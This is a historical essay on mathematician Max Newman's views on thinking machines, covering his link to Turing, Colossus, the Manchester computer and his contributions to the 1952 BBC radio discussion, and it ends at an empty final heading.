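# Max Newman's place in histories of machine intelligence and the Turing test

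## Max Newman and the postwar argument about thinking machines

Max Newman (1897–1984) was an English mathematician who worked mainly in topology. He taught Alan Turing mathematical logic at Cambridge, headed a codebreaking section in the Second World War, and started the project at Manchester University that produced the first working electronic stored-program computer. He also took part in most of the early British debates about whether machines could think. He joined a seminar on the subject at Manchester in October 1949 and gave a BBC radio talk in 1951. On 10 January 1952 he recorded a radio discussion, "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?", with Turing, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC Third Programme broadcast it on 14 and 23 January.

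Historians of these debates write mostly about Turing, who published the main arguments and proposed the test that now carries his name. Newman's biographers hardly mention the debates. Wylie and Good's (2004) Oxford Dictionary of National Biography entry, *Newman, Maxwell Herman Alexander*, covers his topology, codebreaking and computer project but not the debates, although Good had worked under him during the war. The Times obituary, *Max Newman*, does not mention them either. It is therefore still worth asking what Newman thought about thinking machines and whether later writers have judged his views fairly.

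"Ally", "mild supporter" and "sceptic" are loose labels here, because the speakers disagreed about whether a computer could ever hold its own in conversation, how soon it might do so, and whether such a machine would be thinking. Someone could agree with Turing on the first two questions and still deny that the machine would be thinking. Newman may have sided with Turing on some of these questions and against him on others.

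### From the Cambridge lectures to "Computable Numbers"

Newman became a fellow of St John's College, Cambridge, in 1923 and a university lecturer in 1927. Turing attended his lectures on the foundations of mathematics in 1935. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Alan Turing* that Turing learned at these lectures of the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, posed by the German mathematician David Hilbert. It asked for an effective method, a step-by-step procedure that would always determine correctly, in finitely many steps, whether a given mathematical proposition is provable. To prove that no such method exists, Turing first had to define a method precisely, which he did by describing a machine.

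Newman later suggested that the idea of a machine had come from his own lecture. In an interview with Christopher Evans for the Science Museum's oral history of computing, he recalled explaining what mathematicians mean by a constructive process. In the version printed in Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), Newman says he told his audience that it was "a purely mechanical machine", and adds, "I may even have said, a machine can do it." The transcript in *Max Newman* (Communications of the ACM, 2013) dates the interview to 1975 and has "purely… mechanical" instead of the odd "mechanical machine". Later retellings tidy the wording to "mechanical process".

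The claim thus rests on Newman's own memory, forty years after the lecture, and he hedged it ("I believe", "I may even"). It is plausible, but the word "mechanical" was not original to him. Hodges notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people had often used it of Hilbert's approach to mathematics. Newman also did not claim the invention. In the same interview he credited Turing with the "extraordinary definition" that followed, and in his 1955 memoir of Turing for the Royal Society he stressed how bold the step was, as Hodges reports in the Routledge Encyclopaedia of The Philosophy of Science's *Turing* (2002). Even if the lecture did prompt Turing, we can infer little from it about Newman's view of machine thought, because calling a rule-bound procedure mechanical does not imply that a machine could think.

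Newman received the draft of Turing's paper, "On Computable Numbers", in April 1936. The paper describes machines that have a scanner, an endless tape divided into squares, and a finite number of internal states. The scanner reads one square at a time. The machine can print or erase a symbol, move one square along the tape, and change its state. A table of instructions specifies what it does for each combination of state and symbol. One of Turing's examples uses four states to print 0 1 0 1 for ever, with a blank between digits. In the first state, the machine prints 0, moves right and enters the second. In the second, it moves right and enters the third. In the third, it prints 1, moves right and enters the fourth. In the fourth, it moves right and returns to the first.

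Turing then wrote such a table as a string of symbols and put the string on the tape of another machine. This second machine looks up the line that applies to the first machine's current state and symbol, carries it out, records the result, and looks up the next line. It is a universal machine because, with one fixed table of its own, it can do the work of any machine whose table is on its tape. The stored program of a modern computer follows the same principle. The instructions are stored in memory in the same form as the data, and the operator changes the task by loading different instructions. Users of earlier electronic machines had to reset switches and plugs.

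How directly the computers of the 1940s descend from Turing's 1936 paper is disputed, and Newman's testimony is part of the evidence. In a 1954 obituary of Turing, he wrote that the universal machine was "entirely theoretical in purpose", but that Turing was "even then interested" in building one. Leo Corry's *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers* (2017) dismisses this and similar testimonies as "invariably vague and unsupported". Corry points out that the calculating device Turing began to build in 1939, for a problem about prime numbers, was an analog machine of pulleys and wheels modelled on a tide predictor and owed nothing to the universal machine. Newman's recollections in general call for caution, because he was a loyal friend and they tend to favour Turing.

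Newman's loyalty to Turing is well documented. When the Princeton logician Alonzo Church published a solution to the decision problem before Turing, Newman wrote to the London Mathematical Society that Turing's method was different enough to deserve publication. The two men were still arguing about logic by post in about 1940. Newman's letters seem to be lost, but Copeland prints two of Turing's replies. In one, Turing quotes Newman as finding it hard to see what formal logic is about, if not "finding proofs which can be checked on a machine". Turing thought this "much more radically Hilbertian" than his own attitude, because it seemed to tie mathematics to one fixed machine and left no room for the intuition needed to choose between machines. He doubted that Newman quite meant it. Still, in this exchange Newman put machine-checking at the centre of mathematics while Turing defended intuition,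 which would be surprising if Newman were a sceptic about machines by temperament.

### Bletchley Park and Manchester

At the end of August 1942 Newman joined the Government Code and Cypher School at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking headquarters. He worked on "Tunny", the British name for a German teleprinter cipher that carried messages between the High Command and army commanders. William Tutte, another member of the Research Section, had found a method of attacking Tunny that required comparing two long streams of 0s and 1s and counting the places where they agreed. This took far too long by hand, so Newman suggested using electronic counters. He then headed a section known as the "Newmanry", which first ran a partly electronic machine. From the end of 1943 it ran Colossus, the first large-scale electronic digital computer, designed by the engineer Thomas Flowers.

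Some reference works get this wrong. The IEEE Computer Society's *Maxwell (Max) Herman Alexander Newman* says he led the codebreakers working on Enigma, the better-known cipher machine on which Turing made his name. Copeland's article *Colossus: Its Origins and Originators* (2004) explains that Tunny was "quite distinct from Enigma" and that Colossus was never used against Enigma. Newman's experience with Colossus matters to the later debates because he had seen thousands of electronic valves work reliably together, day and night, when few other mathematicians knew of such a machine.

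Newman moved to Manchester as professor of mathematics in September 1945. On 8 February 1946 he wrote to John von Neumann, the Princeton mathematician who was planning his own computer, that he hoped to start "a computing machine section", "having got very interested in electronic devices of this kind". He had decided to do this about eighteen months earlier, around the summer of 1944, when Colossus was already running. He added that he was "in close touch with Turing" and complained that good circuit engineers were "both rare and not procurable when found".

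Hodges, who found the letter in the Library of Congress in 1979, writes in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The World's First Working Universal Turing Machine* that Newman intended the machine for pure mathematics, in algebra and topology. One example was the Four Colour Theorem, then unproved, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The published extracts from the letter contain nothing about imitating the brain. Newman wanted a research instrument for mathematicians, and an instrument that helps to prove theorems can be worth the money without thinking. But his aim did bring him close to one part of Turing's question, because people usually regard proving theorems as thinking.

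The Royal Society granted Newman £35,000. Two engineers from wartime radar research, F. C. Williams and Tom Kilburn, built the machine. Williams later recalled that Newman and Turing "took us by the hand" and explained how a computer keeps track of its numbers. A small prototype ran its first program on 21 June 1948. Newman had offered Turing a post that March. Turing, tired of delays at the National Physical Laboratory in London, accepted and became deputy director of the Computing Machine Laboratory, which had no director. The official reason for the appointment, minuted in October, was that Turing's 1936 paper had first set out the idea of "a truly universal machine".

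Newman soon left further development of the machine to the engineers. The government wanted a full-scale version for atomic weapons calculations, which he opposed, according to Communications of the ACM. In 1949 he did give the prototype a real mathematical problem, a search for large prime numbers of a special form, which attracted newspaper attention. Hodges contrasts Newman's "very careful statements" to reporters at this time with Turing's announcement that Manchester wanted to know how far a machine could think for itself. Newman may have disagreed with Turing, or he may just as easily have been choosing his words as a head of department with a grant to protect.

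### The objection and the test

Much of the public argument was about a remark by Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later debaters usually added "only" to the second phrase, and that version, known as Lovelace's dictum, became a standard reason for denying that machines think. The argument was that a machine just follows the programmer's instructions, so any intelligence in the result belongs to the programmer. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise, and that a machine able to learn might go beyond what its makers had put into it. Anyone who took a side in these debates had to address the dictum, so a speaker's response to it is a useful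 guide to his position.

The Turing test comes from the same year. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because the answer to the question would depend on how people use the words. The game has three players: a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with the other two, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, Turing restated the problem with a man in the woman's place, so that the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being.

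In this version, the interrogator always faces a pair and knows that one of the two is a machine. Turing changed that arrangement on the radio in 1952. He admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that ought to be called thinking and still fail to pass as human. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. A colleague could accept either the test or the forecast without accepting the other.

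### The other speakers and the later writers

Jefferson (1886–1961) held the chair of neurosurgery at Manchester until 1951. He was already the best-known opponent of the idea that machines could think, having told the Royal College of Surgeons in June 1949 that "when we hear it said that wireless valves think, we may despair of language". Turing answered him in the press and again, at more length, in the 1950 paper. There was no ill will between them, and after Turing's death Jefferson wrote to Turing's mother that her son "had real genius". Braithwaite (1900–90), who chaired the 1952 discussion, taught philosophy at Cambridge and was, like Turing, a fellow of King's College. He worked on the philosophy of science and on the theory of games and decisions. Newman therefore spoke alongside one declared advocate, Turing, and one declared opponent, Jefferson.

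Sara Turing, Alan's mother, published a memoir of him in 1959. Hodges, a mathematician, wrote *Alan Turing: The Enigma* (1983), the biography on which most later accounts draw. B. Jack Copeland, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, edited Turing's papers, including the 1952 discussion. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the same university and Copeland's frequent co-author, writes about Turing's conception of intelligence and his test. Allan Jones, of the Open University, studies the history of science broadcasting and has examined the BBC's early programmes about computers. Bernardo Gonçalves, a Brazilian scholar of Turing's thought, reads the test as Turing's answer to particular critics, including Jefferson. Jonathan Swinton, a mathematical biologist, wrote *Alan Turing's Manchester* (2019), about the city and the circle in which Turing and Newman worked.

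### What the evidence can show

The surviving typescript of the 1952 radio discussion comes closest to a direct statement by Newman. It gives his words at some length, in reply to other people's arguments, though a speaker on the radio may take a position to suit the programme. Someone else wrote the notes of the 1949 seminar and, as Copeland remarks, compressed them. They can show that Newman raised a point, but hardly how firmly he meant it. His 1951 talk has the advantage that he spoke alone and could choose his subject.

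Letters are better evidence of Newman's motives. His letter to von Neumann dates his plans and shows what he told a fellow mathematician before any public controversy. His correspondence with Turing would be better still if both sides survived. William Newman gave his father's surviving papers to the library of St John's College in December 2001, according to the Archives Hub catalogue, long after Sara Turing and Hodges had published their books.

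Memoirs and interviews need more care. Newman wrote about Turing in 1954 and 1955 as a bereaved friend, and he may have praised ideas in Turing's work that he did not hold himself. He was nearly eighty by the time he could speak of Colossus. William Newman's chapter *Max Newman* (2006) describes him talking about the war "hesitantly, choosing his words carefully", because the authorities still restricted what he could mention and because discretion had become a habit. Nobody had forbidden him to discuss thinking machines, but Evans's interview dates from the same years, and a vague phrase in it may reflect caution or failing memory as much as doubt.

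Biographers and historians can give first-hand testimony only if they knew the people concerned, as Sara Turing knew her son and Good knew Newman. Their judgments are only as reliable as the documents they use. When two of them disagree about Newman, the first question is whether they read the same text.

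## How the script of the 1952 BBC discussion survived and was published

The BBC recorded the 1952 discussion but did not keep the recording, according to Hodges's The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook. When Diane Proudfoot wanted to play extracts from Turing's broadcasts at a talk, she had to record actors reading a script instead, according to *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* (2015), an IEEE Spectrum article based on her research. Anyone studying what Newman said must therefore work from typescripts, which lack the tone of voice that might show whether he meant a remark as a joke, a concession or a challenge.

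Two versions of the script survive. One is a typescript among Turing's papers at King's College, Cambridge, which Copeland used for his printed text. The other is the final version as broadcast, which includes the speakers' late changes and is in the BBC Written Archives Centre at Caversham, near Reading.

### The envelope at King's College

The Turing Digital Archive's catalogue entry for the King's script (*AMT/B/6*) describes two copies of an undated typescript, 61 sheets in all, in an envelope. On one copy Turing's mother wrote, "This script is sent with the consent of the BBC". The other is marked "Please return to R.O. Gandy". Robin Gandy was a logician and a former student and close friend of Turing's, and Turing left him his mathematical papers. The A. M. Turing Trust assembled the file.

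The catalogue gives no date for either note, and it is unclear who Mrs Turing sent her copy to. But the notes show that she had the BBC's permission to pass the text on, and that somebody lent out a copy and wanted Gandy to get it back. Turing's family and friends were handing the script around, presumably after his death in 1954.

Nobody, then, had to rediscover a lost document. The BBC's own transcripts were not lost either, though Allan Jones writes in the abstract of *Pioneers on the air* that the Caversham transcripts of early computer broadcasts "have received little attention from historians". The "recovery" of the 1952 discussion can properly mean only that editors printed it and scholars began to use it in arguments about Turing. Even this took time. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, an article in the Rutherford Journal, credits Copeland with revealing in 2003 that Turing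 declined on the radio to define thinking, although Turing's words had by then been in print for four years.

### From Sara Turing's memoir to the printed text

Sara Turing published the earliest account of the broadcast in her 1959 memoir. The chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* gives the date, the four speakers and a few lines on who took which side, including a brief judgment of Newman. She reports that her "non-expert friends" found the programme amusing and mostly comprehensible. In describing the earlier radio series, she calls her son's talk of May 1951 the second and leaves out the mathematician Douglas Hartree. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, lists Hartree first, Newman second and Turing third. These minor slips suggest that she did not check her account against the BBC's records.

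Her book also included an unpublished lecture of Turing's, "Intelligent Machinery: A Heretical Theory". The 1952 discussion was not published for another forty years. Hodges discussed it in his 1983 biography, on pages 450 to 452 of the 1992 edition according to Jones, so readers of the standard life of Turing could learn about the programme long before they could read the whole text. The editor of the 1992 volume on machine intelligence in Turing's *Collected Works* included neither the discussion nor Turing's solo talk of 1951, which Jones finds curious. The editor might have justified leaving out the discussion on the grounds that three other people wrote much of it. Permissions may also have been an obstacle. When IEEE Spectrum quoted the broadcast in 2015, it acknowledged the BBC, as well as the owner of Turing's copyright and, for Max Newman's words, Damien Newman.

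Copeland printed the full text for the first time in *Machine Intelligence 15*, a volume in a long-running series on artificial intelligence that grew out of workshops. He correctly dates the volume 1999. Muggleton (1998), in *Machine Intelligence Volume 15*, dated the preface November 1998, and dblp, a computer science index, lists the book in *15. Machine Intelligence 1995* as published by Oxford University Press in 1999. dblp lists Copeland's chapter, *A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing*, under 1995 because it files the papers under the year of the workshop, which met in Oxford in July 1995.

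The discussion takes up twelve pages near the end of that volume, after chapters on robot vision, drug design and a program for handling electronic mail. Historians would not usually look there, and the chapter's title names only Turing.

Two books made the text much easier to find in 2004. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, included it in his anthology *The Turing Test*. In the *Introduction*, Shieber (2004) says that the anthology collects all of Turing's writings on the test for the first time, including "little known ephemeral material". Rapaport, in a review also titled *The Turing Test*, lists three such "ephemera": the 1952 discussion, the 1951 talk and the "heretical theory" lecture. Copeland, who had printed the same three pieces together in 1999, reprinted the discussion as chapter 14 of the second book, *The Essential Turing*, with an introduction and the names of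 all four speakers under the title. Hodges, in his online bibliography *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*, also lists a printing in Cooper and van Leeuwen's *Alan Turing: His Work and Impact* (2013) and notes that a scan of the typescript is available online.

Newman's place in the credits varies. *The Essential Turing* names him last of the four, whereas the King's catalogue names him first. So does Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, who cites the discussion as a work by "Newman, Turing, Jefferson, and Braithwaite". The contents list of the 2013 volume gives only the title. The order of the names matters little, but the word "interview", which Shieber and Rapaport both use, is misleading, because Newman and Jefferson had their own arguments to make and were not there just to question Turing. Smith (2005), reviewing Shieber's anthology for linguists in *The Turing Test*,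 includes Newman only among Turing's unnamed "eminent peers".

All these printings are in books about Turing, his test or artificial intelligence. Newman's 1951 radio talk was still unpublished in 2004, when Jones summarised it. So editors had printed Newman's broadcast views on computers only when he shared a programme with Turing, and most readers have encountered him as a secondary figure.

### How the BBC made the programme and who heard it

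Proudfoot found in the BBC's files that the four speakers read out prepared comments, as was usual at the time. Because Newman had time to choose his words, the discussion is better evidence of his considered opinion than an unscripted one would be. It is poor evidence of how he reacted on the spot to Jefferson's objections, which he had probably seen beforehand.

He may also have been fairly free to say what he wanted. The producer, Theophilus Stephen Gregory, was a former Methodist minister who had become a Roman Catholic. He was responsible for most of the Third Programme's broadcasts about computers in these years, which Jones attributes to his interest in philosophy and theology. Maurice Wilkes, who built the Cambridge computer EDSAC and spoke in the 1951 series, told Jones fifty years later that Gregory had given him no briefing and had asked him only to change how he pronounced some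 words. If Gregory treated the 1952 speakers in the same way, the opinions in the script are their own. But a discussion needs more planning than a talk, because each speech has to answer the one before it, and Proudfoot does not explain who fitted the four parts together.

The BBC's letters also record doubts about Turing as a broadcaster. In 1950 Archibald Clow, a producer looking for new speakers, met him in Manchester and reported a "definite hesitation in his speech". Clow also suspected that a poor reception for the 1950 paper had made Turing "excessively cautious". Christopher Holme, a more senior colleague, overruled Clow and wanted Turing to have "the fullest opportunity to develop his argument". Proudfoot quotes nothing comparable about Newman. A letter explaining why the BBC invited Newman might show whether the producer expected him to support Turing or to take a position between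 Turing and Jefferson.

The programme went out at 9.35 on a Monday evening, between French chamber music and a Schubert piano sonata, and lasted nearly 45 minutes. The BBC estimated the audience at about 100,000, which was normal for the Third Programme. Jones cites an estimate of around 90,000 for one of its broadcasts in 1949, when popular programmes on the BBC's other networks attracted a few million. Nearly a third of Britain could not receive the Third Programme clearly, or at all.

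Of the listeners the BBC polled, 54 per cent gave the discussion an A or A+. One called it "a pure gem", while another thought it sad to hear "men of such learning wasting 45 minutes". Several complained that the speakers had never defined thinking. Proudfoot does not give the number of people polled, and the listeners rated the programme as a whole. The figures show that a small audience mostly enjoyed it, but not whether anyone found Newman persuasive or even noticed a difference between his position and Turing's.

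### Was it the earliest recorded discussion of artificial intelligence?

Copeland introduces the text as "the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence". Whether he is right depends on what counts as a record and as a discussion. The notes of the 1949 seminar at Manchester are older, but Copeland mentions them only in a footnote and evidently does not regard them as a transcription.

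Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, lists BBC programmes from 1946 to 1956 whose texts survive. The 1952 programme is the only one on the list in which several people discuss computers together. Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, announced Turing's planned computer at the National Physical Laboratory in November 1946. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter described a mechanical pet in February 1948, Jefferson gave a sceptical talk in September 1949, and the physicist Donald MacKay gave two talks on "mind-like behaviour" in June 1950. Each of them spoke alone. A 1949 series, "Physical Basis of Mind", had eight speakers, but the BBC spread it over seven dates and, judging by its title, it was about the brain.

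Copeland's description therefore fits what Jones found at the BBC, but it is harder to defend worldwide. Transcripts of the Macy conferences on cybernetics in New York were published from the 1949 meeting onwards, and some of the exchanges compare the brain with a digital computer. In 1952 nobody separated explaining brains from building thinking machines very firmly, so these exchanges are relevant even if the scientists there had little interest in building such machines. A safer claim would be that the 1952 BBC discussion is the earliest known broadcast discussion of the subject with a full text.

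### Which words did Newman speak?

Copeland reports at the end of his introduction in *The Essential Turing* that his source is marked "Not checked in Talks Department with 'as broadcast' script". The BBC's Talks Department, which produced such programmes, had not compared this copy with the script as broadcast, so it might differ from what listeners heard.

The warning appears to have been justified. According to Proudfoot, all four speakers departed from the original script before the programme went out, and Turing made the most changes. She does not explicitly say that this "original script" is the copy at King's, but the marking on that copy makes it likely. Turing's biggest change was to a passage on learning by analogy, as when a cosmologist compares the expanding universe to an inflating balloon. In his introduction, Copeland draws particular attention to Turing's explanation of analogy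 in the King's script. Readers who quote that explanation may be quoting a version that Turing revised before the broadcast.

Copeland calls the document at King's a script, and Jones calls it a transcript. A script sets out what the speakers planned to say. BBC clerks typed the transcripts of the 1951 talks from the discs, so those record what the speakers actually said, except where Jones found that the clerks had misunderstood a technical point. Copeland's word is safer for the King's document, given the marking and Proudfoot's account of late changes.

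There seems to be no published line-by-line comparison of the King's script with the as-broadcast script. Proudfoot describes only one change in any detail, and Turing made it. She implies that Newman changed less than Turing did, but doesn't say what he changed. His changes may have been trivial, but even adding or removing an "if" or a "perhaps" could affect how far he appears to agree with Turing. Jones noticed a similarly small revision in the script of Turing's 1951 talk, where Turing had cited the opinion of a "well known" mathematician and somebody had crossed out "well known".

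Comparing the printed editions does not help much, because Shieber cites the same file at King's as Copeland. Where their texts agree, this shows only that both followed the same typescript.

One exchange involving Newman has some independent support. In the King's script, he suggests that it will be a long time before a machine stands any chance in Turing's test "with no questions barred", and Turing answers, "at least 100 years". Proudfoot, who must have known both versions to describe the changes, quotes these phrases as words spoken on the radio. Near the end of the script, Newman also suggests what a machine would have to do before people agreed that it had begun to think. Proudfoot's article does not mention this passage, which Copeland named "Newman's test", so the evidence for it still depends on the King's script.

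Until someone publishes a comparison, it is best to attribute Newman's exact words to the King's script and not to rest an argument on a single qualifying phrase. The points he develops at length, or that another speaker answers, are less likely to have been revised late, because removing one would have meant rewriting the reply as well.

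## What Newman says in the script and how its editors read him

Newman speaks sixteen times in the text that *The Essential Turing* prints from the King's script. In the first half he mostly tells Jefferson what existing computers can do. Later he defends them against a dismissive description of how they work, but he also questions some of what Turing expects of future machines. Quoting only one of these speeches can make him sound like either an ally or a sceptic.

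### The jury and "at least 100 years"

On the radio Turing describes a different test from the one in his 1950 paper. Members of a jury, who "should not be expert about machines", type questions to a contestant in a distant room. Each contestant is either a man or a machine pretending to be one. The jury judges quite a few contestants, one at a time. The machine may pause before answering or make spelling mistakes to seem more human. It passes if it deceives a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing proposes to call a machine that passes a "Grade A" machine, to avoid assuming that it thinks.

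Copeland considers the 1950 version better, because jurors who are determined not to be fooled tend to call everyone a machine. At the January 2000 round of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. In the 1950 version, the interrogator has to choose between one human and one machine, and so cannot call both of them machines.

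Newman is the first to comment on the timing. He would like to be there for the match, and perhaps to make up some of the questions, but he expects a long wait if there are "no questions barred". He does not say that a machine could never pass. Turing readily agrees that the wait will be long, replying "at least 100 years". Eight months earlier, in his talk of May 1951, Turing had thought it probable that by the end of the century people would find it extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's. Newman's condition that no questions be barred makes the task harder, which may explain the longer forecast.

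### Learning, new concepts and the mosaic

Jefferson asks how existing machines would do in the test. Newman says they are best at mathematical computing but could also handle questions that "can easily be made" numerical, such as finding a train from London to Manchester. The simplest program would check whether each train in the timetable called at both places. Newman admits this is a "dull, plodding method", but as he understands Turing's rules, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method", provided the right answers come reasonably quickly.

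Newman says a machine could get better with practice, because it stores its instructions in the same form as its data and so can change them. He describes a routine for a chess problem in which White must force checkmate in two moves. The machine picks a first move at random and works out all the consequences. If the move fails, the machine prints "wrong move" and stops. If the move succeeds, the machine prints the solution and replaces the instruction to choose at random with an instruction to try that move. The next time somebody starts the machine, it gives the right answer at once. Newman thinks "this can fairly be called learning", and Jefferson accepts the word.

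It is a very limited kind of learning. The machine does not cross off failed moves, so in a position with thirty legal moves it would need thirty starts on average to find the right one. What it then remembers is no help with any other problem, whereas people, Jefferson remarks, go on to apply what they have learned to other problems. Still, the example answers Lovelace's dictum in a small way because, as Newman points out, the programmer need not know the solution beforehand.

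Newman then raises a harder version of the same objection. He says it is a long way from solving chess problems to inventing a new mathematical concept, and his example is the concept of "number". It includes the integers, the real numbers used to compare lengths, and the complex numbers, which involve the square root of minus one. Greek mathematicians had different words for the first two kinds and no single idea that covered both. Mathematicians had only recently worked out a general notion that included all three. Sorting things by a given property would not have been enough, because somebody first had to think of the property. Newman asks whether anyone can "even guess" how a machine could do this if its programmer "had not the concept in his own mind".

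Turing replies that concepts take the form of words and combinations of words, and that a machine could combine words more or less at random and "give them marks for various merits". Newman asks whether this would take a prohibitively long time. Turing concedes that it would be "shockingly slow", but says the machine could start with something easy, such as grouping rain, hail, snow and sleet as "precipitation". This does not really meet Newman's point, because the machine would need rules for awarding the marks, and Turing has just said he would not like to give any. But Newman only asks how a machine could invent a concept and never says that it could not.

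His strongest speech on the machines' side comes a little later. Turing has remarked that people stop calling a process thinking once they can see how it works. Newman agrees that people are disappointed to learn that the big computers only add and multiply, and use the results to decide what to add and multiply next. But he says that concluding "That's not thinking" is "rather begging the question". He compares this to looking through binoculars at the pictures in the old churches of Ravenna and saying that they are only "little coloured stones with cement in between". A computer's operations are equally simple, but Newman sees no obvious limit to the "patterns of thought they could imitate".

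The comparison refutes one argument, that nothing made of simple steps can amount to thinking. It gives no positive reason to believe that computers will think, and the word "imitate" leaves open whether a perfect imitation of thought would itself be thought. Newman is more committed here than in his questions to Turing, but he does not say that machines can think.

### How long would it take to analyse chess?

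Towards the end Newman complains that too much of the argument is "about what hypothetical future machines will do". He says that a program to make the Manchester machine analyse every possible variation of chess would take only an hour or two to write, but "thousands of millions of years" to run. He thinks it most unlikely that engineers will ever make computers more than "a thousand or two times" faster, and even a machine two thousand times faster would need at least a million years. He therefore calls it "science fiction" to assume that future machines will do the job in a flash.

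His forecast about hardware was badly wrong. The Manchester machine of 1952 was the Ferranti Mark I, which took about 1.2 milliseconds per instruction, according to the University of Manchester's *The Ferranti Mark 1*. It multiplied more slowly; The Engineer's *The world's first general purpose computer* quotes a 1951 report that it multiplied 600 pairs of ten-digit numbers in two seconds, or 300 pairs a second. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the fastest supercomputer in November 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, performed 2.198 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second in the standard test. That is about 7 × 10¹⁵ times the Ferranti's multiplication rate. The two machines do not do quite the same arithmetic, and LineShine divides the work among nearly 14 million processor cores, but even one of those cores is some 500 million times as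 fast as the Ferranti.

At LineShine's speed, Newman's two thousand million years would shrink to about nine seconds. His conclusion still holds only because he also underestimated the size of the job. The American mathematician Claude Shannon had already estimated that size in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), and *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) sets out the reasoning. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, which makes 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, variations.

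The table shows how this affects Newman's argument. The last column assumes, far too generously, that a machine can deal with a whole game in a single operation.

| Machine | Operations per second | Newman's estimate of the job | Shannon's 10¹²⁰ variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferranti Mark I | 300 | 2 × 10⁹ years | about 10¹¹⁰ years |
| The fastest machine Newman expected | 600,000 | 1 million years | about 5 × 10¹⁰⁶ years |
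| LineShine | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 9 seconds | about 10⁹⁴ years |

Shannon's figure counts lines of play, many of which pass through the same positions, so a program that recognised repeated positions could save a great deal of work. But Newman was right that no increase in speed would be enough for the plodding routine he described. He may have used "thousands of millions of years" simply to mean "never".

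But a machine does not need to analyse chess completely to play it well. Shannon's paper also described a program that would discard unpromising moves and score positions by a formula, and later chess programs beat the best human players by searching selectively. Turing's reply to Newman was closer to the truth. He agreed that time would cause "all the real technical difficulty", but pointed out that brains do such things in a reasonable time, so there had to be a better way.

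### Proudfoot and the stored conversations

In IEEE Spectrum, Proudfoot uses Newman's phrase to answer a later objection to the Turing test. Critics object that a machine could pass by searching a huge database of ready-made conversations for a suitable reply, though it would obviously not be thinking. Proudfoot replies that Newman and Turing "made it clear" that such brute-force searches might take "thousands of millions of years".

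Newman, however, was talking about working out variations in chess, and the phrase was his alone. Looking up a stored reply is a different task and can be quick. Suppose a judge has 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns. The database must then provide for 10⁶⁰ conversations. If they are in order, a program can find the right one by repeatedly halving the list. This takes about 200 comparisons, which the Ferranti could have made in a second or so. But nobody could compile and store a list with more entries than the earth has atoms.

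Newman's speech can still support a reply along Proudfoot's lines. He insisted that solving a problem means solving it "within a reasonable time", and nobody could build the database in a reasonable time. This reply works if the test is a practical guide to whether a real machine thinks, but not against a philosopher whose objection requires only that a machine could conceivably pass without thinking. Proudfoot denies that Turing meant to define thinking, so she can fairly prefer the practical reading.

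Newman's timetable example is still awkward for her. In it, a machine searches a stored table, and Newman says that Turing's rules do not allow anyone to object to the method. If somebody managed to build the database, it would be allowed to pass under Newman's reading of the rules.

### Newman's test

Braithwaite brings the discussion back to whether a machine can make up new concepts. Newman replies that there are two questions. One is what people would require before agreeing that a machine does everything they call thinking. The other is where "the doubtful territory" begins, meaning the thing nearest to ordinary computing that existing machines perhaps cannot do. Copeland calls Newman's answer to the second question "Newman's test".

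Newman tentatively suggests ("I think perhaps") that the machine would have to solve mathematical problems "for which no method is known", as men do. He calls this "a much more modest aim" than inventing concepts. A mathematician with a new problem tries out analogies, has an idea, tests it, and if necessary waits for another. This resembles the chess routine, except that a moderately good mathematician's ideas are "pre-selected" rather than random, so one of the first few has an appreciable chance of working. Newman believes that if a machine could imitate "this sudden pounce on an idea", everyone would agree that it had begun to think.

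Copeland summarises the requirement as solving a problem "for which no effective method exists", but this changes the requirement. Turing proved in 1936 that no effective method exists for the decision problem, which covers every mathematical proposition. The Four Colour Theorem was a single problem, still unsolved in 1952, for which no method was known.

A single question of this kind always has an effective method. Suppose one program prints "yes" and stops, and another prints "no" and stops. Either four colours are enough or they are not, so one of these programs gives the right answer and is an effective method for the question, even if nobody can tell which one it is. Only an infinite class of questions can lack an effective method, because for any finite list there is a program that prints the right answers in order. Asking for a proof makes little difference, since a machine could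 go through all possible proofs in order of length until it found one that worked. Mathematicians in 1952 lacked an idea that would get them to a proof of the Four Colour Theorem in a reasonable time.

Copeland's wording also makes a poor test. If the machine has to solve every case of a class that has no effective method, no computer can pass, because its program would be an effective method. If one case is enough, a program that proves 1 + 1 = 2 passes, since that is one case of the decision problem. Copeland probably meant only to condense the passage, but if the machine must solve every case, his wording makes Newman's modest aim impossible and makes Newman seem much more sceptical. At the 1949 seminar, Newman mentioned Gödel's paper on the limits of formal systems, but he says nothing about such limits in this speech.

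### How the two tests stand in 2026

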